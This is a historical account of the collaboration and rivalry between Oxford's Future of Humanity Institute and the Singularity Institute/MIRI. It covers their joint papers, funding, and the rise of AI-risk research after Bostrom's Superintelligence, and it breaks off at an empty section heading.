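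FHI's second Winter Intelligence Conference, in December 2012, ran alongside AGI-12, one of a series of meetings for researchers who want to build general AI. Ben Goertzel had organised the 2008 and 2009 meetings in that series while he was the Singularity Institute's director of research. FHI's part, AGI Impacts, covered how such machines might affect the world, and selected papers from it were due to appear in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*.

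The Singularity Institute offered $1,000 for the best paper there on how to give a general AI a safe design or safe goals. Bill Hibbard, a retired computer scientist from the University of Wisconsin, won it. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports the prize and, a few paragraphs later, that Hibbard had become one of the institute's research associates. Shulman also gave a talk at AGI Impacts on whether people could use untrusted brain emulations to produce trusted ones.

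In return for a thousand dollars and a speaker, the institute had gained an associate with a doctorate and some publications. Its eight peer-reviewed publications for 2012 include two papers by Hibbard from the AGI-12 proceedings and one by Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had by then hired. Two more had a co-author at FHI. So five of the eight came either from a joint project or from a conference held next to FHI's. The institute counted five publications for all the years before 2012, and two of them were the chapters in Bostrom's book. The surge in publications that so pleased Muehlhauser owed a lot to Oxford, even though the institute was trying to build its own academic record.

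### The joint papers

Staff of the two institutes wrote at least eight papers together between 2012 and 2016.

| Paper | From the Singularity Institute or MIRI | From FHI | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| How We're Predicting AI | Sotala | Armstrong | Conference proceedings, 2012 |
| How Hard is AI? | Shulman | Bostrom | *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012 |
| Why We Need Friendly AI | Muehlhauser | Bostrom | *Think*, 2013 |
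| The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, 2014 |
| Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement | Shulman | Bostrom | *Global Policy*, 2014 |
| The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions | Sotala | Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, 2014 |
| Corrigibility | Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky | Armstrong | AAAI workshop, 2015 |
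| Racing to the Precipice | Shulman | Armstrong, Bostrom | *AI & Society*, 2016 |

The division of labour is best documented for the first paper, because that paper contained a mistake. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature and assembled 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used them in *How We're Predicting AI* to test popular beliefs about forecasters. They found no sign that people tend to predict AI for the end of their own lives. The most common prediction they found, in every period, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

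Armstrong presented the work at the 2012 Singularity Summit, where he thanked the institute for inviting him and thanked Sotala, who was absent, for co-writing the paper. In a partial reversal of the usual roles, the institute had collected the data and hosted the event, while Armstrong, of FHI, gave the talk.

Four years later Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the finding about experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. Sotala (2016) explained that the error came from a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant. Such mistakes are easy to make when one person prepares the data and another interprets it. Neither peer review nor having an Oxford author had prevented the error. Grace found it because Armstrong and Sotala had put their data online.

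Armstrong and Sotala had meanwhile written a sequel with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) examines five well-known forecasts, including the one behind the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. The journal accepted the paper within a month, in April 2013, then took a year to publish it. Sotala no longer worked at MIRI when it came out, and in its *New Paper* announcement MIRI credited him with contributing while he was there.

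"How Hard is AI?" seems to combine Shulman's subject with Bostrom's. Some people argue that since unguided evolution produced human intelligence, competent engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom took this argument seriously but pointed out that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question, so people would find that it had evolved on theirs even if this almost never happens. The existence of human beings is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that intelligence is easy to produce. Bostrom had written his first book on this kind of selection effect. Shulman's name comes first, which suggests that he did much of the writing.

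"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each deciding how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but the fewer the winner has taken, the more likely a disaster is. If everybody knows that one team is slightly ahead, that team can take only a few precautions before a more careless rival overtakes it. Surprisingly, the danger can therefore grow when the teams learn more about each other. According to Sandberg's summary of the paper, a winner-takes-all contest can push people towards haste.

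The division of labour in the remaining papers is harder to trace. "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" ranges from fair algorithms to whether a machine could have moral status, and combines an academic philosopher's interests with Yudkowsky's. The embryo paper belongs to FHI's older work on human enhancement, and Shulman was helping Bostrom with a subject that had little to do with the Singularity Institute's mission.

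"Why We Need Friendly AI", a seven-page article in a magazine that philosophers write for general readers, is interesting mainly for its title. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term, and some academics associated it with an amateur group in California. The Future of Humanity Institute's director put his name to the article anyway, which suggests that he was not trying to distance his institute from that group.

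One researcher, Dewey, belonged to both institutes. He had been a software engineer at Google and was a Singularity Institute research associate when FHI hired him in 2012. That January, Sandberg (2012) had passed on an advertisement for a three-year post on machine superintelligence, with a salary between £29,099 and £39,107, in *Oxford – Postdoc Research Fellowship*, an email to the Extropians' mailing list. The post was the Alexander Tamas fellowship, and the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) gives Dewey that title. Oxford now paid him, but he remained an associate of MIRI, according to his TEDxVienna biography. The Singularity Institute counted his work as its own, though FHI could claim it too.

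### What the directors told donors

When Bostrom took questions from the Oxford Transhumanists, a student society, on 10 October 2011, someone asked which of the two institutes to give money to. He said that if one were about to go under, he would probably choose that one. Otherwise he declined to choose, and said there was an advantage in having "one academic platform and one outside academia". He said that being inside a university made it much easier to interest other academics and postdocs, and to be heard by policymakers and the media. The Singularity Institute had no large bureaucracy, so it could hire people without the usual credentials and run something like LessWrong.

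Muehlhauser had written much the same thing a few weeks before, in a comment on Sotala's comparison. He praised FHI's credibility and said that the Singularity Institute's independence let it do "weird things" that worked, such as the Harry Potter story and the Summit. He repeated the argument in his 2012 reply to Karnofsky and added that, as far as he knew, Bostrom had not read his original comment. If so, the two directors reached the same view separately. But both were answering donors, and both had a reason not to tell them that a friend's institute deserved less.

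The person who had asked Bostrom the question was slightly disappointed. He wrote under the LessWrong post *New Q&A by Nick Bostrom* that the two charities were unlikely to be equally good, and surely only one could be the best. Another reader suggested treating them as two departments of a single charity, since FHI could work out which risks mattered and the Singularity Institute could deal with AI. Someone then asked whether it was a conflict of interest for one department to decide if the other was the best place for donations.

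The questioner was right that complementarity does not settle where to give, because two organisations can need each other and still differ in how much good they would do with another thousand pounds. The choice is harder because additional donations to FHI would have paid for work fairly similar to the Singularity Institute's, done under Oxford's rules and at Oxford's prices, judging by the plans for unrestricted money that Bostrom had described to donors in the comment Sotala reposted.

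The overlap between the two institutes was growing while both directors were explaining how they differed. By July 2012, Muehlhauser was telling donors that FHI had spent nine months on AI risk and planned at least another twelve. He called this important work that people should support, and argued in the same document that his own institute could buy several kinds of AI safety more efficiently than anyone else.

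The two institutes competed mildly for the donors they shared. Muehlhauser once described the Singularity Institute as apparently the world's leading transhumanist organisation. When a reader objected, he said he had been thinking of independent organisations, not branches of universities, and offered to change the wording. The reader was relieved that the exchange had not turned into a fight. Geography also limited the competition. One American considered donating to FHI but found that he would have to give to a separate organisation and write in FHI's name. He was not confident the money would arrive, so he left his existing donations as they were.

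### Whether the association hurt FHI

There is little sign that the Singularity Institute's bad reputation, which Muehlhauser had acknowledged, made academic partners more cautious about FHI. Oxford University Press published work by Yudkowsky in 2008, and the Martin School gave FHI its second large grant in 2011. Philosophy journals continued to publish papers that Bostrom wrote with co-authors from the Singularity Institute.

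This doesn't prove that working with the Singularity Institute did FHI's reputation no harm. A reviewer or an appointments panel that thought less of FHI because of the association would probably not have put that in writing. Bostrom was also in an unusually strong position because he had a publication record from before FHI existed, and a junior philosopher with the same co-authors might have had a harder time.

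The more the two institutes collaborated, the less an outsider could learn from their agreement, which probably weakened the credibility of both. Two groups of experts strengthen each other's case when they reach the same conclusion separately, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been talking to each other since their Extropian days, and their staffs wrote papers together and went to the same conferences.

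### MIRI turns to mathematics

The Singularity Institute's strategic plan of August 2011, from about a month before Muehlhauser first called the two institutes complementary, made "public-facing research" the top priority, as he recalled in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). He was soon pushing for the same kind of academic papers that FHI already produced. Nothing in the first five years of joint work suggests that the two institutes had agreed to divide the labour. Yudkowsky wrote for an Oxford book because Bostrom was editing one, and FHI lent its name to a blog because its associate wanted to start one. The account of the institutes as having separate jobs came later, when donors asked for it.

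By the end of 2012 Muehlhauser was acting on that account. In the December newsletter he wrote that the institute had spent 12 years mainly building a movement, and had succeeded well enough to turn to research. Most of the money from the sale of the Summit went into a fund for a Friendly AI team. The new Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had taken over the institute's training in clear thinking.

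The institute had already tried the kind of research it wanted to do next. For a week in November, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz worked on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI at its offices in Berkeley. They mainly wanted to find out how large such a team should be and whether they could make progress on the problem. They thought their result was worth between one and three papers. It concerned how a logical system might assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own beliefs, which matters for a machine that has to reason about itself before changing its own program. By October 2013 Christiano had presented a later version at Harvard and was preparing it for a journal.

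Muehlhauser gave his reasons that month in the conversation with Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt, which MIRI (2014) published the following January. He believed that nobody else would make the technical progress. He also thought that some questions about strategy could be answered only by people trying to design a safe system, not "from a philosopher's chair", and that mathematics attracted exceptionally able people. He added that MIRI had much more success engaging academics through technical work than through strategy. So the institute whose advantage was supposed to be freedom from academia changed its research partly to reach academics, though in a different discipline from FHI's.

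Yudkowsky wanted people who would do the research themselves, rather than people who would influence someone else. He had never had much hope of handing safety results to another project at the last minute, because he thought safety had to be part of the design from the beginning.

Steinhardt said that mathematicians might not have the best skills for this work. He also doubted the reasoning behind it, because he thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. Amodei was not convinced that an AI would necessarily be dangerous if it contained a vision program that had learned from data in a way nobody could inspect. MIRI was counting on systems whose behaviour people could largely reason about in advance. Both objections have held up well, since companies went on to build mostly the kind of system Amodei described.

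Muehlhauser said that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy, community-building and rationality training, and that other groups now did this work, naming FHI, CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford. FHI's share was strategy, which covered how and when powerful AI might arrive, what different people would do about it and which policies might help. When MIRI left strategy, FHI did not have to take on anything new, because Bostrom had been working on those questions for his book since about 2009.

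In September 2011, a reader commenting on Sotala's post proposed nearly this arrangement. He suggested that when the Singularity Institute spun off its rationality training, it might also pass its work on existential risk to FHI and keep the mathematics of Friendly AI. He called the idea fanciful. Two years later it was a fair description of what had happened, except that FHI was not the only place where the existential risk work was done.

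The division of labour was never complete. Muehlhauser set up a reading group for the nearly finished draft of *Superintelligence* and invited some mathematicians from MIRI's workshops, because he wanted them to think about strategy as well. FHI kept its technical researchers, including Armstrong, who in 2015 joined Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein to write about *corrigibility*, the problem of designing an AI that will let people correct it or switch it off. Armstrong had been working on a version of that problem at FHI since 2010. Six years after an AAAI panel had thought the warnings over-hyped, they presented the paper at an AAAI workshop.

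## How AI risk gained recognition, and what Oxford contributed

The danger of advanced AI began to gain wide recognition in 2014 and 2015. Within a few years there were conferences on the subject, a grant competition for academics and some very large donations. Accounts usually begin with *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom published with Oxford University Press in 2014. The book is also the best evidence that academic standing mattered, because the Singularity Institute had made a similar case for more than a decade and most AI researchers had ignored it.

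### The book and its admirers

Bostrom spent five years on *Superintelligence*, which began in 2009 as the AI chapter of his planned book on existential risk. As the chapter grew, a study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and Sandberg recalls that these discussions also produced several separate papers. Ough retells the book's fable, which Bostrom leaves unfinished, about sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests. They go looking for an owl's egg, ignoring a nervous sparrow called Scronkfinkle who thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl.

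Part of Bostrom's discussion of controlling superintelligent AI came from Yudkowsky, whom the book credits for his 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses came from FHI's own journal articles. Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized" discussions already under way among people worried about AI, and names these two theses as examples. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and Muehlhauser, among dozens of others. This was fair and normal academic practice, but few readers study acknowledgements, and the public came to associate the argument with Bostrom.

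The book became a New York Times bestseller. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. Derek Parfit is said to have considered it a "work of importance". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits the book with partly motivating the founding of OpenAI, which Altman and Musk helped to start in 2015 to develop the kind of AI Bostrom had warned about.

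None of these admirers was an AI researcher, and Parfit had been Bostrom's housemate. Their praise made the book famous but was little evidence of whether specialists agreed with it. The specialists were friendlier than Karnofsky had expected, which helped change his mind.

In October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in New York. Sandberg describes this as an invitation to address the General Assembly, while Ough says Bostrom briefed a UN committee. As a university professor with a bestseller, Bostrom was easy for diplomats to invite.

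### From a book to a research field

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity in Boston, brought 79 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for three days of talks on AI. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), they included leading AI builders from companies and universities as well as experts in economics and law. The organisers kept journalists out and forbade anyone to repeat a speaker's remarks without permission. The AAAI panel had suggested in 2009 that the public be reassured, and a closed meeting let researchers discuss their doubts without alarming anyone or looking foolish.

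The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) said on its website that it had helped organise the conference and write its technical agenda. The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for "robust and beneficial" AI. By the end of the year, 8,600 people had signed the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, as the charity announced in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The charity used the money for what its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* calls the first peer-reviewed grants programme of its kind. Researchers submitted almost 300 proposals, asking for $105 million in total. The charity's president, the physicist Tegmark (2015), reported in *And the winners are…* that expert reviewers chose 37 teams, which shared about $7 million.

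Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money so that good proposals would not go unfunded and the academics who applied would feel they had spent their time well, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant*. Until then, a computer scientist who wanted a paid job working on AI risk had few options besides the two institutes and groups close to them. Now hundreds of academics had written proposals, and the winners could do the work in their own departments.

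FHI still had to persuade AI researchers that its subject contained any science. Sandberg writes that its members began to attend and publish at AI conferences partly in response to these doubts, and partly out of interest. FHI had already been surveying AI experts about when they expected major advances. The surveys found little consensus, but running them showed that FHI took AI researchers' opinions seriously. FHI also hired people who ran experiments. Owain Evans helped create a widely used test of whether language models tell the truth. Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Companies now use this method for every major language model.

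Oxford's philosophy faculty could not vouch for technical work on AI, so FHI had to earn its standing among computer scientists separately, much as MIRI did. When Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its first large grant to FHI, it noted that FHI's skill in machine learning was "somewhat limited" and that this might reduce its credibility on the subject.

### What the two institutes received

Grants give a rough measure of what the new recognition was worth to each side.

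| Year and funder | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | $250,000 |
| 2016, Open Philanthropy | – | $500,000 |
| 2017, Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2018, Open Philanthropy | up to £13.3 million | – |

Sandberg's figure for FHI in 2015 is probably too high. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced the competition's largest award, about £1 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run jointly. That was roughly $1.5 million at the time, so Sandberg seems to have counted Cambridge's share as FHI's. Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt won FHI's other two grants, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. MIRI's $250,000 went to Benja Fallenstein.

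Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank explanation of its 2016 grant to MIRI. MIRI was by then working mainly on the mathematics of how an ideally reliable AI would reason, and Open Philanthropy found the work very hard to judge. It asked MIRI for its five best recent results. MIRI provided papers on four of them and presented the fifth, which was not yet written up, in person. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each paper, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who had left FHI and now worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme as a whole.

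The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. They agreed the work was not trivial, and one thought few computer scientists could have written the paper on computer-checked proofs. But Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a clever graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. This was probably the most damaging judgement, since AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning.

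MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed without a great deal more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. It was right, but because it expected a poor review either way, the result is weak evidence about whether it had made progress. The advisers were also not neutral, since Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei had all just helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a rival programme based on machine learning. Christiano had thought about these questions the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

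Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year, which would have covered most of what MIRI wanted. The grant was partly a reward for past work. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else paid attention, and had inspired other useful researchers. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

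A year later Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI to $1.25 million a year, mainly because of one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), the reviewer was a machine-learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field. The review was the kind of endorsement Karnofsky had asked for in 2011, though most of Open Philanthropy's other advisers were still sceptical.

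FHI's 2017 grant rested on different evidence. Nick Beckstead, who investigated it and had led the investigation of MIRI, called *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date and hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He also valued FHI's collaboration with DeepMind. His reservations were that junior researchers got little guidance and that Bostrom was responsible for so much of the best work that extra money might not achieve much. The published explanation mentions no outside review like the one MIRI went through. Part of the reason must be that a book on strategy has no proofs to check, and thousands of readers had already judged this one for themselves. Beckstead had worked at FHI, so he knew it well but was not a detached judge of it.

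In 2018 Open Philanthropy promised FHI up to £13.3 million. Oxford University reported that £6 million of this was firmly committed and the rest depended on hiring. Much of the grant was never spent. At about $1.30 to the pound, Open Philanthropy's promises to FHI in 2017 and 2018 totaled about $19 million, or about $10 million counting only firm commitments, compared with $4.25 million for MIRI from 2016 to 2017. FHI also worked on biosecurity and trained young researchers, so not all of its money was for AI.

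FHI also won grants from conventional academic funders. The European Research Council awarded it €2 million to study how to make decisions under deep uncertainty, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, supported it too. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI's research to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research Open Philanthropy might fund.

### Whether Oxford's name made the difference

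The order of events suggests that academic standing caused the recognition. A charity without academic standing argued for years but failed to persuade most AI researchers. An Oxford professor then published much the same argument, and within a year there was an international conference and a grant competition. Plausibly, this was because researchers who didn't want to be associated with MIRI could cite Bostrom instead. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of presenting the problem had often made AI researchers more dismissive, or reluctant to work on safety in case people associated them with MIRI.

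Being at Oxford does not seem to have been enough to win recognition for AI risk. FHI had been there since 2005 and included AI in its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, but the AAAI panel was still sceptical a year later. Oxford's name also helped FHI's other subjects much less. Sandberg says whole brain emulation has remained a small, specialised field. Eric Drexler joined FHI in 2011 and published a book on nanotechnology two years later, but his idea of tiny machines that build things atom by atom still attracted little funding or scientific attention.

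AI was different because the technology had started to work. Bart Selman had already cited progress in machine perception as the main reason many of his colleagues changed their minds. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also connects the field's growth with practical use, dating the formalisation of AI safety to the mid-2010s, when organisations were beginning to adopt AI systems. Progress in deep learning explains the timing better than Oxford's influence does, but it does not explain why people who noticed the progress worried about losing control of superintelligent machines rather than only about jobs or biased algorithms. Progress created demand for books about where AI was heading, and Bostrom had spent five years working on one.

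Stuart Russell's support probably influenced computer scientists more than Bostrom's did, since many of them had learned AI from Russell's textbook. But his support was not independent of FHI. He gave the keynote address at an FHI conference on the philosophy of AI in September 2013, before *Superintelligence* appeared, and his textbook had summarised Yudkowsky's chapter from an Oxford book four years earlier. In 2016 he founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley.

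Researchers also needed specific problems to work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but credits "Concrete Problems" with turning their philosophy into a technical agenda. Two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" are how to stop an AI from causing harmful side effects and how to stop it from exploiting flaws in the way its designers reward it. A student can run experiments on either problem without having an opinion about superintelligence.

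Musk's $10 million paid for most of the first grants, and his fame brought coverage that few academics could have attracted. He had praised Bostrom's book before he gave the money, so his support may have been partly due to the book. Ough adds that Musk's enthusiasm later became a risk to FHI's reputation.

Years of recruiting online also played a part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writing, including the Harry Potter story, was formative in their decision to join the field. The same writing reached some of the donors. Jaan Tallinn, one of Yudkowsky's early converts, had become a supporter of the Singularity Institute before 2011, and he helped to pay for the 2015 Puerto Rico conference that the academics attended.

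These explanations are too entangled for anyone to work out from the history how much each contributed, but better evidence could narrow the range. Someone could ask the researchers who signed the 2015 letter when they first took the danger seriously and what persuaded them. If most had changed their minds before the summer of 2014, *Superintelligence* could not have been the cause. An experiment could test the effect of Oxford's name by giving AI researchers the same unfamiliar paper and telling a random half that it came from Oxford and the rest that it came from a small Californian charity. Muehlhauser's informal enquiries in 2012 were a start, but he mostly asked people who already cared.

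Early in 2014 MIRI published *Smarter Than Us*, a short popular book about the danger of AI by FHI's Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong worked at Oxford, as Bostrom did, and his book came out only months before *Superintelligence*, but it made far less of an impression. The comparison is loose because Armstrong's book was much shorter and had no university press behind it. Still, it suggests that Bostrom's Oxford affiliation was not what made *Superintelligence* successful.

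AI risk had gained only limited academic recognition by 2015. Even in 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* described AI safety as a "nascent" community with no independent conference, although the main AI conferences regularly held workshops on it. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that most academics regarded the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, another researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Oxford therefore seems to have helped most with donors, journalists and policymakers, and with a minority of AI researchers. Most academics took much longer to accept the field, and by then AI systems were far more capable.

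### The Cambridge centre

Cambridge University was also willing to host work on AI risk before *Superintelligence* made the subject fashionable. Its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began in 2012, two years before the book came out.

The centre is weaker evidence because it did not develop separately from FHI. Sandberg credits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, with making it a reality. Ó hÉigeartaigh became its founding executive director, and Sandberg describes him working on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge. Tallinn was a member of the centre and a funder of the conference, and the centre shared the largest of the 2015 grants with FHI.

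Two versions of *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* differ on who organised the Puerto Rico conference. The version the Future of Life Institute published (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) names only that institute. The version on the website of CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, also names the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A few years earlier, a university might have preferred not to be named as an organiser of such a conference.

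Cambridge was as prestigious as Oxford, but its new centre produced no book with the reach of *Superintelligence*. This supports the idea that Bostrom's book mattered more than university prestige. But the Cambridge centre gave the subject another respectable host and helped bring AI researchers together, which a book could not do and MIRI would have found harder.

### What sociologists say about new fields

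The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, discuss how groups establish research programmes that other scholars resist. They propose that such a movement is more likely to start when high-status intellectuals are unhappy with the prevailing view. They argue that it then does better if it has money, jobs and places to meet possible recruits, and if its members present their ideas in terms that suit the people they want to persuade.

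MIRI's director, Muehlhauser, knew the theory. He interviewed Scott Frickel, who helped develop it, in the same month that *Superintelligence* came out in Britain (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel told him that scientists are largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science. Good ideas are necessary, he said, but the ones that win have supporters who build networks and alliances.

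AI risk fits this description well. The Singularity Institute had complaints about mainstream AI but no high-status intellectuals, whereas Bostrom and later Russell had plenty of status. Martin, Musk and Open Philanthropy supplied money. LessWrong and the Oxford conferences were places to meet recruits. The presentation also changed. In a Future of Life Institute (2015) statement, Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". AI developers could sign a letter in favour of beneficial AI without admitting that their work might kill everyone.

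Every condition the theory counts as favourable was present by 2015, so it is little help in choosing between the rival explanations. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the sociology blog Understanding Society, makes the related criticism that Frickel and Gross identify conditions that help a movement but say little about how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change.

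*New Academic Fields as Social Movements* argues that to gain legitimacy, a new field has to show that existing fields cannot solve its problems, but also win over established academics by following the standards of neighbouring fields. The Singularity Institute explained very well why nobody else was solving its problem, but it was much worse at writing in a way that academics in neighbouring fields respected. FHI had to write that way from the start.

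Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy and looked for historical parallels, choosing several because they resembled AI risk as it stood in 2016. The closest parallels to the Singularity Institute in his *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) are failures. Supporters of cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, and of Drexler's nanotechnology sought public attention before they had done much technical work. They were also rude about scientists in the nearest established fields, who resented the attention and shut them out. By one cryonicist's account, scientists who studied the freezing of living tissue threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser cautioned that both fields might have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

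The Singularity Institute had made both mistakes, and its former director presumably knew it well. AI risk escaped the same fate, and having FHI as a second, more conventional home may have helped. But AI researchers, unlike chemists with Drexler's machines, could not dismiss the feasibility of their own subject for ever.

Bioethics fared better. Doctors had long been the recognised authorities on medical ethics, but in the 1960s and 1970s most American doctors did not want to spend time on the questions raised by heart transplants and research scandals. Philosophers and theologians took up the work. When courts and government commissions needed experts, the bioethicists were ready, and by the 1980s they had largely taken over the subject. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders played a major part. Bostrom was in a similar position in 2014,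 having already studied a question that the people with the best technical knowledge had left alone.

### Whether money bought the legitimacy

Critics see this history less charitably. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They think its ideas entered the mainstream in 2022, helped by large sums from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt that year. They argue that the money funded people and organisations that then shaped how everyone else thought about AI.

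Others go further. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a Trojan horse that wealthy funders used to make transhumanism look like humanitarian work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that companies' safety rules grew out of this community's idea of catastrophe without any democratic discussion. Those rules help determine which tests researchers build, and the tests affect which research can get funding.

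Open Philanthropy's explanations of its grants support part of the charge. It kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly because a large one might look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it had made more grants in the area and worried less about this. It plainly believed that its grants gave recipients standing as well as money. The people involved also came from a small circle. Dewey had worked at FHI, helped to run the 2015 competition in which FHI shared the largest award, and then joined Open Philanthropy. An academic deciding how much weight to give FHI's success in winning grants would want to know about these connections, although they do not prove favouritism and Open Philanthropy disclosed them.

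The usual reply is that philanthropists often fund new subjects before universities do, as they did with bioethics, and people don't dismiss medical ethics as a fraud because of it. Donors such as Tallinn were also convinced before they gave money. One funder published a page comparing MIRI's work to that of an unsupervised student, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to buy respectability for its friends.

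The two institutes' accounts provide a stronger reply. MIRI's income was $1.6 million in 2015, while FHI's was about £1 million a year (a little over $1.2 million) in early 2017. MIRI had at least as much income as FHI when FHI's academic reputation was far ahead, so money alone did not buy academic standing. This does not fully answer the critics, because donations to FHI paid for Oxford posts that gave people years to write, whereas MIRI could pay for its researchers' time but not for Oxford posts.

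The critics have a stronger case about what came afterwards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes requiring researchers to share their materials so that outsiders can check the community's claims. Transformer, whose main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, reports that much of the field now publishes on its own forums and depends on a small circle of donors. It argues that when safety researchers left academia behind, they gave up the legitimacy they could have inherited from it. Muehlhauser had weighed the same tradeoff in 2011, when the Singularity Institute had very little legitimacy.

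## What happened to each institute's standing after 2018

In 2018 FHI was richer and better known than ever, but it closed six years later. Open Philanthropy's promise of up to £13.3 million was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. MIRI was also well funded, but was about to stop publishing most of its research.

### FHI outgrows its faculty

FHI began with Bostrom and three salaried researchers. According to Sandberg, it had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. Its largest team was the Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up in 2017 to study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Another team worked on biological risks. The Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, gave promising young researchers two years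 to look for important questions.

Ough writes that FHI was by then larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Bostrom told him that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them when they retired 40 years later. That is an exaggeration, but an office set up for such appointments would have struggled with dozens of short contracts for AI researchers and biologists.

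Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued "peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals that get cited a lot", while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years FHI had to publish such papers because its researchers needed to look respectable to other academics. After *Superintelligence*, donors were willing to fund its ideas directly, so FHI had much less reason to produce the kind of work the faculty respected.

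Outsiders disagreed in the same way when FHI closed. In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, the former research scholar Fin Moorhouse listed more than a dozen ideas for which FHI deserved significant credit. One was the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic will probably take it, even if most of the others think it unwise. The list awed readers, but another commenter pointed out that a typical philosophy faculty would see rather few papers for nearly two decades of work.

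### Two accounts of the quarrel

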